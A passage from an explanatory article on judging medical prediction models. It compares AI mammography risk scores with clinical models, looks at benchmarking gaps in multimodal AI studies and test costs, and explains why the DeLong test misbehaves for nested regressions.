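Arasu and colleagues started with 324,009 women in a Californian health system whose 2016 screening mammogram, with further tests if needed, showed no cancer. They excluded women with previous breast cancer or a known high-risk gene. Running AI on every mammogram would have cost too much, so they drew a random sample of 13,628 women and added everyone else who developed cancer by August 2021. The resulting sample had 18,019 women, 4,584 of whom developed cancer, and they weighted the results to represent the whole group.

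One study compared the BCSC model with five algorithms that used only the mammogram. Mirai, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was trained to predict cancer up to five years ahead. The other four were trained on cancers found within two years of the mammogram, and one of these only on cancers found within three months.

Over five years, the BCSC model had an AUC of 0.61 and the algorithms had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. All five gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The tenth of women with the highest AI scores included 24% to 28% of those who developed cancer, while the tenth with the highest BCSC scores included about 20%.

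The BCSC model may have been at a slight disadvantage. The health system's records did not show which benign biopsies had found the kind of cell growth that raises risk, so Arasu and colleagues classed these biopsies as lower-risk. This can't explain much of the gain, because only 6% of the women had ever had a benign biopsy. The result applies only to the BCSC model. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* attributes the AUC of 0.61 to Tyrer-Cuzick, but Arasu and colleagues did not test that model, which might have done better or worse.

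### Cancers already visible in the scan

A cancer found a few months after a mammogram was probably present when the woman had the scan. An algorithm that gives her a high score may have picked up a faint sign of the tumour, which is detection rather than prediction. Both are useful, but a woman who may already have cancer needs another scan soon, while one whose risk is high over the next five years might consider more frequent screening or preventive drugs.

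The BCSC model was not built for detection. Its AUC hardly changes with the time since the mammogram, whereas those of some algorithms fall:

| Model | Cancers in the first year | Cancers in the second year | Cancers from the second to the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCSC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Mirai | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MammoScreen | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| ProFound AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
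| Mia | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GMIC | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Mia's AUC gain over the BCSC model was 0.09 in the first year but only 0.02 over the next four years. Mirai's gain was 0.06 in both periods, which is better evidence that it predicts future cancers.

The last column still includes cancers found in the second year. The AUC for a group of cancers is roughly the average of the AUCs for its parts, weighted by the number of cancers in each, so we can estimate the AUC for cancers found more than two years after the scan. It is about 0.66 for Mirai, 0.64 for MammoScreen, 0.62 for Mia and 0.61 for the BCSC model, each accurate to about 0.01. Mia therefore seems hardly better than the clinical model for these later cancers.

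Arasu and colleagues excluded cancers that radiologists found on the 2016 mammogram. Studies that keep such cancers report much higher AUCs. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested Mirai on 20,187 Swedish mammograms, of which 741 led to a diagnosis within two years. Mirai's AUC was 0.88 for all 741 cancers, but 0.76 for the 217 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed more than 60 days after the mammogram and before the next screening. It was 0.71 for cancers that emerged after at least one more round of screening, up to seven years later. The 0.88 and 0.76 imply an AUC of about 0.93 for the 524 cancers found at screening, so most of the 0.88 came from ranking women whose cancers radiologists had already caught.

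The same effect probably explains why Mirai did worse in California than in earlier studies. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai's original tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. Arasu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of current and future cancers in the earlier work. *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction* (2026), a review of 41 studies, found a median AUC of 0.75 in studies that included cancers diagnosed on the original scan and 0.68 in studies that excluded them. That gap is larger than any of the five algorithms' gains over the BCSC model across five years.

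Removing cancers found at screening does not fully separate predicting future cancers from detecting existing ones. In the Swedish data, Transpara Detection, a commercial program for finding tumours, matched Mirai on interval cancers (AUC 0.76 for both) and nearly matched it on later ones (0.70 against 0.71). Wang and colleagues suspect that Mirai relies on signs of existing tumours and may miss subtler patterns in the tissue. But the detection program may also respond to lasting features of the breast that raise risk, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the AUCs alone.

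Transpara Risk, which its developers trained only on mammograms that radiologists had cleared, did best on both interval cancers (0.81) and later ones (0.74). It uses the detection program's score as an input, along with texture and density. Wang and colleagues set both programs to flag about 10% of healthy women. Of the 217 interval cancers, the risk program flagged 24 that the detection program missed, and neither program flagged another 104.

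Studies of advanced cancers found years after a mammogram give stronger evidence that AI can predict cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes one such study, by Vachon and colleagues, of cancers found between 2 and 5.5 years after a clear mammogram. Breast density had an AUC of 0.624, and adding an AI score raised the AUC to 0.679.

### What the questionnaire adds to the scan

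Researchers usually ask what the scan adds to the clinical model. A screening service that already runs AI on every mammogram would want to know the reverse, because it has to decide whether to go on collecting family histories. Arasu and colleagues fitted a model that combined each algorithm's score with the BCSC score, so their results for all cancers within five years answer both questions:

| Algorithm | AUC alone | AUC with BCSC | Scan's gain over BCSC | BCSC's gain over scan |
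|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| MammoScreen | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| ProFound AI | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mia | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GMIC | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Adding the AI score to the clinical model raises AUC more than adding the clinical model to the AI score, but all ten gains are above zero. The BCSC model adds least to Mirai and ProFound AI. If the Mirai and BCSC scores were independent, the Framingham formula would give a combined AUC of 0.70 instead of 0.68, so the two overlap somewhat. Some overlap is expected because the BCSC model includes breast density, which Mirai can detect in the mammogram.

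An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Mammography-Based Future Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Schopf, Ramwala and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to the questionnaire. Of the seven studies it found that compared AI using images alone with AI using images plus clinical factors, six showed no significant improvement from adding the clinical factors. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Review Reveals About Mammography-Based AI and Breast Cancer Risk*, co-author Christoph Lee and colleagues suggested that services might not need to collect these factors, which would save effort and avoid relying on women's memories.

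The evidence for stopping is weaker than "six of seven" suggests. A study with too few cancers can miss an AUC gain of 0.01 or 0.02. Arasu and colleagues had more than 4,000 cancers, and adding the BCSC score significantly improved all five algorithms over five years. It did not significantly improve any of them for the 259 cancers in the first year. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Mammography-Based Future Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* covers the literature only up to September 2022, so it does not include these results.

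Cancers already present at the time of the mammogram can also make the questionnaire seem less useful than it is. If many of the tumours are already visible, the AI ranks those women as high risk from the image alone, and adding family history barely improves the ranking.

The review's main comparison is between median AUCs of 0.72 for AI using images alone and 0.61 for density or clinical models. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so the difference of 0.11 is not an AUC gain as defined here. In Arasu and colleagues' direct comparison, the largest gain in five-year AUC for an algorithm on its own was 0.06.

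Even a small gain might justify a questionnaire that a clinic already uses, though probably not a new one for every woman screened. The questionnaire can also help women who have never had a mammogram decide when to start screening, a use that AUCs don't measure. AI can't do this because these women have no image to analyse.

### Age, density and earlier results

Clinical models do poorly in breast cancer partly because no common risk factor separates women well. The numbers of women in each category in Arasu and colleagues' study allow a rough AUC for each BCSC factor alone, ignoring differences in length of follow-up:

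| Factor alone | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|
| Age, in ten-year bands | 0.58 |
| Breast density, in four categories | 0.54 |
| First-degree relatives with breast cancer | 0.54 |
| Any previous benign biopsy | 0.53 |

Age provides most of the baseline's predictive power, so leaving it out would greatly weaken the baseline. It is also free to obtain for every patient. Breast density looks like a weak predictor here partly because older women tend to have less dense breasts but a higher risk of cancer, so each factor masks some of the other's effect until a model includes both.

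A strong baseline should include breast density, even though it comes from the mammogram, because radiologists already report it. In the Swedish study, the only comparator apart from other AI programs was density, which had an AUC of 0.64 for interval cancers. The public dataset gave ages only as 40–55 or over 55, so it could not support a full clinical model.

Earlier results matter for similar reasons. A benign biopsy can raise a woman's risk, and a suspicious mammogram that later tests cleared might also be informative. Including these results in the clinical model is more important when the AI uses earlier scans. In *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, a score from one mammogram had a five-year AUC of 0.71, and adding up to four years of earlier mammograms raised it to 0.78. Age alone had an AUC of 0.54, and adding it to either score changed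 nothing. The study shows clearly that earlier images help the algorithm, but to show how much the algorithm improves on what a doctor knows, researchers would have to give the clinical model the same history, including past density readings, recalls and biopsies.

### Controls matched on age

Many studies save money by analysing every woman with cancer but only a selection of women without it, called controls. Researchers often match the controls to the women with cancer by age. This is sensible for testing whether a marker is associated with cancer independently of age, but it distorts comparisons of AUCs. According to *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, such matching is pervasive in biomarker research and biases estimates of how well markers predict.

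Suppose that age alone has an AUC of 0.60, the other clinical factors together 0.58 and an AI score 0.64, and that all three are independent. The formulas used for the Framingham markers then give these AUCs:

| Model | Controls chosen at random | Controls matched on age |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical score with its published weights | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Clinical score refitted to the sample | 0.63 | 0.58 |
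| AI score alone | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Refitted clinical score plus AI score | 0.69 | 0.66 |

After matching, age no longer differs between the groups, so a refitted score can separate them only by the other factors. The published score does even worse because it still gives weight to age, which now adds only noise. The AI score's lead in AUC over the published score grows from 0.01 to 0.09, although neither model has changed. The AUC gain from adding the AI score to the refitted score grows less, from 0.06 to 0.08.

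Age matching may also lower the AUCs of real algorithms, because breast tissue changes with age and a network can partly infer a woman's age from her mammogram. The overall bias depends on how much of each model's performance comes from age. A study of density software, *Preliminary evaluation of the publicly available Laboratory for Breast Radiodensity Assessment (LIBRA)*, warns readers to interpret its AUCs in light of the age matching.

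Researchers can correct for this if they know the larger group the controls came from. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, examines a method that weights each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection. If a study included one in ten of the eligible women over 60 and one in fifty of the younger ones, each older control would count as ten women and each younger one as fifty. Arasu and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their comparison group at random.

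### The FDA's comparator

In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Allix5, Clairity's software for estimating five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. The FDA (2025) created a new device category for it. *FDA-Approved AI Tools for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a list revised in July 2026, includes no other authorised tool for predicting breast cancer risk and describes Clairity's product as based on Mirai.

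The main study covered 77,511 mammograms from 44,112 women at five American centres, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics republishes. It compared Allix5 with a fixed target, not with a clinical risk model tested on the same women. The target required the lower end of the AUC's 95% confidence interval to be at least 0.64, a figure based on the performance of traditional models. Allix5 met it with an AUC of 0.70 (0.69 to 0.72).

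When the researchers excluded current cancers, meaning those diagnosed within 90 days of a suspicious reading, the AUC fell to 0.66. The 439 mammograms they removed were only 0.6% of the total but, judging by the reported cancer rates, accounted for nearly a fifth of the cancers. The AUC still exceeded the target, but only by 0.02.

Even that 0.02 can't be treated as a gain over traditional models, because the target comes from other populations. In these women, a traditional model might have had an AUC of 0.61, as the BCSC model did in California, or it might have had 0.66. The lack of a direct comparison matters especially for Black women, whom the FDA wanted to examine separately because traditional models tend to predict less well for them. With current cancers excluded, Allix5 had an AUC of 0.63 in Black women and 0.68 in white women. It may still predict better than traditional models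 for Black women, but we can't tell from this study.

The FDA's conditions for this type of device require evidence of discrimination and calibration, results for important subgroups, and clinically justified targets. They do not require a comparison with a clinical model on the same patients.

The Allix5 study and all 41 studies in the 2026 review were retrospective. The review, which covered literature up to February 2025, called for prospective evaluation before services adopt such models. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston already offers the Clairity Breast score with routine mammograms.

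Mixing detection with prediction can also make the predicted risks too high. In the Allix5 study, the tenth of women with the highest scores had an average predicted risk of 9.05%, close to the observed risk of 9.19%. When current cancers were excluded, the predicted risk was 8.65% but the observed risk was only 5.73%. Mirai also predicted too many cancers in the California study, up to twice as many as occurred in some risk groups. Arasu and colleagues think this is because its developers calibrated it to both current and future cancers. The FDA says doctors should consider the Allix5 score only after the radiologist has finished reading the mammogram, so the figures without current cancers are the relevant ones for a woman whose mammogram is clear. The product's labelling warns that scores above 5%, especially those above 10%, may greatly overestimate risk.

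## Models that combine scans, tests and clinical data

A multimodal model makes predictions from two or more kinds of data that staff have to collect separately, such as a CT scan, a blood sample and the patient's medical history. The models that combined a mammogram score with the BCSC questionnaire are simple examples. Hospitals usually have the medical history already, so they have to decide whether an extra scan or assay is worth acquiring. Someone has to order and pay for it, the patient has to go through it, and the result has to arrive before the doctor decides what to do.

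Reviews of these models nearly always find that combining data improves prediction. *Is Multimodal Better?* (Benani et al., 2025) found that multimodal models did better than single-source models in 91% of cases across 97 studies, but rated 41% of the studies at high risk of bias. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024) found an average AUC gain of 0.062 in a subset of 48 of the 432 papers it reviewed. Of all 432 papers, 22% reported no comparison with a single-source model, and few of the others tested the gain for statistical significance.

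The gain also depends on which single source the researchers choose. Ji, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal data fusion of dual-modal DWI-ADC MRI and clinical variables*, predicted which stroke patients would be disabled or dead after 90 days. They tested four models on the same 85 patients, 18 of whom had a poor outcome:

| Model | AUC | Gain of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scan alone | 0.857 | 0.094 |
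| Six clinical facts | 0.943 | 0.008 |
| Older published clinical score | 0.946 | 0.005 |
| Scan and clinical facts combined | 0.951 | – |

Only the combined model's gain over the scan model was statistically significant. Its AUC was 0.008 higher than the clinical model's, which means it correctly ranked about ten more of the 1,206 pairs that can be formed by matching each patient who had the outcome with each who did not, among the 85 patients. Ji and colleagues suggest that the bedside score of stroke severity already captures much of what the scan shows. If they had compared the combined model only with the scan model, they could have reported a gain of nearly 0.10 from combining data, even though almost all of it came from the clinical data.

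### A separate model for every source

Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, examined how often researchers do what Ji and colleagues did. Feng calls a study completely benchmarked if it fits a separate model for each data source in the combined model and tests them all on the same patients. If the combined model uses a CT scan, laboratory values and clinical history, the study also needs scan-only, laboratory-only and clinical-only models. Blanking out the scan in the finished combined model doesn't count, presumably because a model that has learned to rely on a scan may do worse without it than a model built without it.

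An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the combined model has an AUC of 0.83:

| Comparator | AUC | Gain of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values alone | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| CT scan alone | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Clinical history alone | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Clinical history and laboratory values | 0.81 | 0.02 |

All four gains are correct, and a paper could report any of them in its abstract. Complete benchmarking requires the first three comparators, and the gain over the strongest of them is 0.04. But a hospital that already has the history and blood results and is considering the scan needs the fourth comparator, the model without the scan, which complete benchmarking doesn't require. This problem arises only with three or more sources, which about one in eight of Feng's studies used, because with two sources the model without the scan is the clinical-only model,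 which complete benchmarking already requires.

Some studies that leave out a comparison still answer the hospital's question. Researchers who compare a clinical model with the same model plus a scan have measured what the scan adds, even if they never fitted a scan-only model. But they can't tell whether the scan alone would have done as well, making the clinical data unnecessary.

### How Feng sampled and coded the studies

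The audit covers 177 studies, 81 of them from Benani and colleagues' review. Feng obtained the full text of 95 of the review's 97 studies and excluded those that did not meet the audit's criteria. The audit's other 96 studies come from a random sample of newer papers. A PubMed search returned 926 records published between 28 January 2025 and 30 September 2026. Feng used a language model, GPT-5.6, to screen their titles and abstracts, which produced three groups: 386 that passed, 153 that passed at first but failed a later check, and 387 that failed both times.

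Feng then randomly drew 120, 25 and 25 records from the three groups. The rejected records were worth sampling because many papers mention the comparison with a single-source model only in the full text. Of the 170 sampled records, 16 had no available full text, three duplicated studies from the review and one was a preprint since replaced by a journal version. Of the remaining 150, 96 were eligible. Each eligible study from the first group represents about 3.5 records, and each from the last group about 17, so the percentages for recent studies are weighted estimates.

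Feng took one comparison from each study, between the researchers' main combined model and the strongest eligible comparator on the same test patients. When the researchers did not name a main model, Feng chose one using a fixed order of rules that ignored the models' scores, which avoids the false gains that come from picking the best of several models. Feng did not count published clinical scores used unchanged as comparators, so the audit tests whether new data add information but gives little evidence about whether the models would improve on tools that doctors use now.

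Feng coded every study, and a second reviewer recoded 36 of them without seeing the first set of codes. They agreed on whether benchmarking was complete in 33 of 35 studies (94.3%). The kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. Agreement ranged from 88.6% to 100% on the other items of evidence and was 85.7% on how strongly a paper claimed clinical value, which takes more judgement.

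### Smaller gains with complete benchmarking

An estimated 88.6% of the combined models outperformed their strongest comparator. Among the 127 studies that gave AUCs for both the combined model and the comparator, the median gain was 0.042, and the middle half of the gains lay between 0.020 and 0.100. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUC of 0.26, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing that model's ranking would have raised its AUC to 0.74 and cut the gain to about 0.05.

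The mean AUC gain was 0.046 in the 79 completely benchmarked studies, which had a model for every source, and 0.080 in the other 48. After Feng adjusted for test set size, period, and whether the researchers had tested both models on patients from elsewhere, the gain was 0.030 smaller in the completely benchmarked studies (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.056).

As with the Framingham score, gains were larger over weaker comparators. The median gain was 0.127 when the comparator's AUC was 0.70 or lower, and 0.023 when it was above 0.90. Leaving out a data source can weaken the best available comparator but never improve it, so this pattern plausibly explains the difference. Gains also tended to be smaller in larger test sets, by about 0.016 for each tenfold increase in patients.

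The difference may have other causes, because Feng only observed which models researchers chose to fit. Researchers who fit a model for every source may also be more careful in other ways, or may study diseases where a second source adds less. Adjusting for the kinds of data and the prediction task reduced the difference only slightly, to −0.026, but no adjustment can account for every difference between studies.

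The result is also less certain for the typical study than for the average. Median regression, which is less affected by a few huge gains, gave a similar difference of −0.026, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.077 to 0.026) includes both zero and a difference more than twice as large as the main estimate. In another of Feng's checks, which expressed each gain as a share of the distance between the comparator's AUC and 1, the interval again included zero, though only just. Removing the 18-patient study hardly changed the main result, so the result doesn't depend on that outlier.

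### Omitting the strongest source

Comparisons within studies avoid differences between research teams. Feng took 78 completely benchmarked studies, found the AUC of the best model for each source, and calculated what the gain would have been without the strongest source's own model. In the invented example, the strongest source is the clinical history, with an AUC of 0.79, and the next is the scan, at 0.74. Without the clinical-only model, the gain would rise by 0.05, from 0.04 to 0.09. Across the 78 studies, the average rise was 0.062 (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.073), which would increase the average gain from 0.046 to 0.108.

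The gain can't fall in this calculation, because the next-strongest model is never better than the strongest. The result therefore shows how much a missing comparator could exaggerate a gain, but real studies don't always omit the strongest source. Feng also calculated that if researchers had fitted only one single-source model, chosen at random, the average gain would rise by 0.035, to about 0.081. That is very close to the 0.080 in the incompletely benchmarked studies. This supports the idea that missing comparators explain the difference, but the two figures come from different sets of studies and could match by coincidence.

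Feng specified the within-study analysis in writing before extracting any AUCs, but after the main analysis was planned. Chance probably accounts for some of the 0.062, much as it inflates the result when researchers pick the best of several machine learning models. The median test set in the recent studies had only 150 patients. If 60 of them have the outcome and two single-source models both have a true AUC of 0.80, the higher measured AUC will exceed the lower by about 0.04 on average, assuming independent errors.

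The same luck affects the comparison between studies. In this example, the model that looks stronger will appear about 0.02 better than it is, which makes the combined model's gain over it look too small. This affects completely benchmarked studies more, because their comparator is the best of at least two. Part of the difference of 0.030 may therefore come from comparators that scored well by chance. In that case, the true gains lie somewhere between the two sets of figures. The effect is smaller where one source is clearly stronger or the test set is large.

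### The clinical-only model among the others

Sixty of the 78 studies included a model built only on structured clinical data, such as age, diagnoses and test results recorded in fixed fields. In 27 of those 60, it was the strongest single-source model or tied for strongest. An image-only model, which may seem the natural baseline to researchers developing an imaging network, would have been no stronger than the clinical model in those 27 studies.

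Even large amounts of molecular data don't always predict outcomes better than clinical data. *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, a review of 48 studies that combined microscope images of tumours with genetic or other molecular data, describes a model called MultiSurv that had a C-index of 0.809 with clinical data alone. With images and several kinds of molecular data, but no clinical data, its C-index was 0.787. Only 34 of the 48 studies compared their combined model with single sources, and the MultiSurv study was the only one of these in which the combined model did not do better.

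In the other 33 of Feng's 60 studies, the strongest source was something other than the clinical data. The gain over the strongest source then measures how much the clinical data add to the scan or assay, but a hospital probably wants to know how much the scan or assay adds to the clinical data. If the researchers had fitted only the clinical model as a comparator, the average gain across all 60 studies would have been 0.044 larger. Feng presents this increase as the effect of a missing comparator. However, the larger gain is the right one for a hospital that has clinical data and no scan, because it measures what the scan would add. The median increase was only 0.007, so a minority of studies with weak clinical models account for most of the average increase.

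Readers can work out both figures from a paper that reports every single-source AUC, provided the clinical model is well built. Feng did not assess whether the clinical models were well built.

### Less benchmarking and more claims

The table compares the studies from the earlier review with the estimates for recent ones.

| Reported in the study | Earlier review | Recent studies (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
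| Separate model for every source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Uncertainty of the gain itself | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Gain tested at another site or in another population | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Calibration of the combined model | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Analysis of the model's value for decisions | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| Performance when one source is missing | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Cost or burden of acquiring the extra source | 1.2% | 2.6% |
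| Prospective evaluation | 0% | 0% |
| Claim of clinical usefulness or better care | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The share of studies with complete benchmarking fell by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 38). This estimate depends partly on five recent studies that the screening had rejected. Each counts as about 17 records, and only one was completely benchmarked. Among the 83 recent studies that passed the screening, 55.4% were completely benchmarked, a fall of 14 points that could just about be due to chance. Some decline seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

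The only clear improvement was in analyses of a model's value for decisions, mostly decision curves, which estimate whether acting on the model would do more good than harm. Studies that included such an analysis were less likely to have a separate model for each data source, and few papers give a hospital both a fair estimate of the model's gain and an estimate of its practical value.

Fewer than half of the studies in either period gave a confidence interval or a significance test for the gain in AUC. Separate intervals for the two AUCs did not count, because they don't give the uncertainty of the difference between models tested on the same patients. Without an interval or test for the difference, a reader can't tell a median gain of 0.042 in 150 patients from chance.

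None of the 177 studies evaluated its model prospectively, that is, by generating predictions for patients as they came in, before the outcome was known. Sixteen used prospectively recruited patients but ran the model afterwards on stored data. Most papers still claimed at least that the model could be clinically useful. Feng counted hedged statements, so many of these claims are mild. But an estimated 13.7% of recent studies said the model would improve care or patients' outcomes, which none of them had measured. Papers with no evidence about decisions claimed usefulness about as often as papers that had such evidence.

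The audit's PubMed search required phrases such as "multimodal deep learning" in the title or abstract, so it may miss some kinds of study, such as papers that added a scan to a regression and called the result a nomogram. Feng checked a second database, Embase, and estimated that it held 73 more eligible studies. Adding a sample of them changed none of the recent percentages for evidence by more than 4.5 points and made the adjusted difference slightly larger, at −0.041. With the sample added, the rise in claims of improved care was no longer statistically significant.

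### The price of another scan or assay

Only three of the 177 studies quantified the cost or burden of acquiring the extra data source. Some newer models include this cost. In *SCOPE-AD*, Yu, Koychev and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses which tests to request and classifies people as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. They gave each test a price, from $50 for a set of cognitive scales to $1,431 for an MRI scan and $2,975 for each of two kinds of PET scan.

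The system almost always requested only the cognitive scales, at an average cost of $50.46 per person. Its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three diagnoses) was 77.70%. Using every available test raised the macro-F1 to 79.59% and the average cost to $5,889.49. The additional 1.89 percentage points therefore cost about $5,800 per person.

These figures probably favour the cheap test, because Yu and colleagues removed the cognitive measures that define the three diagnoses but kept others that are probably closely related to them. The 1.89-point difference is also imprecise. A version of the system that could select only cognitive scales used almost the same tests for almost everyone, yet it scored 74.34%. Two nearly identical sets of data therefore gave results more than three points apart.

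The extra source may also be worth acquiring for only some patients. *SAGEAgent* (Qu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) predicted survival in 170 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, using demographics, scans, tissue samples and genetic tests, in that order. Each source had a burden score based on its price, delay, invasiveness and equipment, and the four sources' scores added up to 1. Tissue samples scored 0.53 and scans 0.14. A language model decided after each step whether to continue. This reduced the average burden by 55%, and the C-index of 0.813 was within 0.012 of the result with all four sources.

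Much of that saving came from skipping the tissue sample for half the patients. Doctors usually need tissue to determine what kind of tumour a patient has and how to treat it, so they would often take the sample anyway, and using it for prediction would then add little cost. The same applies to the stroke patients' MRI scans if doctors had already ordered them for diagnosis, because the relevant cost is that of tests patients would not otherwise have.

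The test tradeoff is one way to weigh a gain against this cost. It is the minimum number of patients who must have the extra test per additional true positive for the test to be worth using. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare an 18-gene urine test with a simpler 7-gene version. In 743 men who were not in the development data, the simpler test had an AUC of 0.784 and the full test had an AUC of 0.81. That difference is not much larger than the 1 to 2 points by which the AUC varied depending on how Tang and colleagues prepared the gene data.

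The test tradeoff lets a hospital put a price on such a difference. If an extra source of data had a test tradeoff of 200, then 200 patients would need it for each additional true positive. At Yu and colleagues' prices, each additional true positive would cost $10,000 if the source were a set of cognitive scales and $595,000 if it were a PET scan.

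## When a predictor is significant but the AUC gain is not

Gallina and colleagues tested whether body mass index helps to predict high-grade prostate cancer. In a regression that already included tumour stage, prostate volume and blood levels of prostate-specific antigen, body mass index was a significant predictor (P = 0.001). But adding it raised the AUC only from 0.718 to 0.725, and that gain was not significant (P = 0.6).

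A predictor can be significant when the AUC gain is not, often because researchers used the AUC test on data it was not designed for. Vickers, Cronin and Begg discuss this case in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (2011) and cite a heart disease study in which the inflammatory protein interleukin-6 was a significant predictor (P = 0.03), but the rise in AUC from 0.773 to 0.783 was not significant. Such a result does not necessarily mean that the predictor is useless or that the AUC can't detect useful predictors.

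### How the DeLong test works

The DeLong test, published in 1988, is the usual test for a difference between two AUCs on the same patients. Its first step is to calculate each patient's share of correctly ranked pairs. For a patient with the outcome, this is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model ranks lower. For a patient without the outcome, it is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model ranks higher.

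In the seven-patient example used to introduce the AUC at the start, the second model differed from the first only in raising one patient's predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.35.

| Risk under the first model | Had the outcome | Share, first model | Share, second model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
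| 0.50 | No | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In both groups the average share equals the model's AUC, which is 0.75 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. The spread of the shares indicates how much the AUC would change if the study had recruited other patients. To get the variance of an AUC, we divide the variance of the shares in each group by the number of patients in that group and add the two results. This gives 0.046 for the first model and 0.035 for the second. The same steps, applied to the two models' shares together, give a covariance of 0.034. The test statistic is then:

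z = (AUC₂ − AUC₁) / √(variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance)

Here z is 0.083 / 0.118, or about 0.7. A difference in AUC is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this gain is not significant (P = 0.48). However, seven patients are far too few for the test to be reliable.

The covariance matters because both models face the same patients. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software manual, explains that patients who are hard to classify tend to be hard for both tests, so the two AUCs rise and fall together. Ignoring this makes the standard error of the gain too large. Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82, each with a standard error of 0.02:

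| Correlation between the two AUCs | Standard error of the gain | z | P value | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 0.48 | −0.035 to 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.32 | −0.019 to 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.002 to 0.038 |

The separate 95% intervals for the two AUCs are 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.78 to 0.86 in every row. They overlap heavily even when the gain is significant, so overlapping intervals don't show whether one model is better.

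### Why a useless marker raises the apparent AUC

The DeLong formula is meant for models that were finished before anyone saw the test patients' data. But in the studies that Vickers and colleagues criticise, researchers fitted two nested regressions and compared their AUCs on the same data.

Even a useless marker usually raises the apparent AUC, because the sign of its weight is fitted to the sample. The weight is positive if high values happen to be more common among affected patients, and negative otherwise. If we compare two equally good finished models, the measured AUC difference should be negative about half the time. In *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011) simulated adding a useless marker and found a negative difference only about 20% of the time.

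This upward bias ought to produce too many false positives, but in fact there are far too few. A short calculation shows why. Let *b* be the weight of the useless marker in the larger model. For small weights, the AUC in the sample is roughly

AUC(*b*) = AUC(0) + *gb* − ½*cb*²

where *g* is a slope that exists only by chance and *c* reflects how quickly a useless marker spoils the ranking as its weight grows. If the fitting picks the weight with the highest AUC, then *b* = *g*/*c* and the apparent gain is *g*²/2*c*. The DeLong formula treats that weight as if it had been fixed in advance, which makes the standard error of the gain |*b*| × SE(*g*), or |*g*| × SE(*g*)/*c*. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives:

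z = ½ × |*g*| / SE(*g*)

If the weight were fixed in advance, z would be *g*/SE(*g*), which can be positive or negative. Fitting the weight makes z always positive but halves its size. To reach 1.96, the chance slope would then have to be 3.92 standard errors from zero, which happens in roughly one sample in 11,000. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so a larger study doesn't help.

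Logistic regression maximises the likelihood instead of the AUC, so real results don't fit this pattern exactly. In one of Seshan and colleagues' simulations with 500 patients, z had a mean of 0.35 instead of 0 and a variance of 0.23 instead of 1. The test was typically significant in only one of 5,000 repeats. According to Seshan and colleagues, the variance is small because all patients' predictions depend on the same estimated weights, whereas the DeLong formula treats patients as independent.

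In *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) also found that z is not normally distributed when the marker is useless. In *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017) later derived the correct distribution for models fitted to maximise the AUC. For one added marker, the gain behaves like a multiple of a squared normal variable, as the *g*² above suggests.

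The test also misses markers that help. Vickers and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 500 patients for each of many settings. The table shows the results when the baseline predictor's average differed by 0.3 standard deviations between the groups and the new marker was unrelated to that predictor. The true gains come from the formula used for the Framingham markers.

| New marker's separation, in standard deviations | True AUC gain | Likelihood ratio test significant | DeLong test significant |
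|---|---|---|---|
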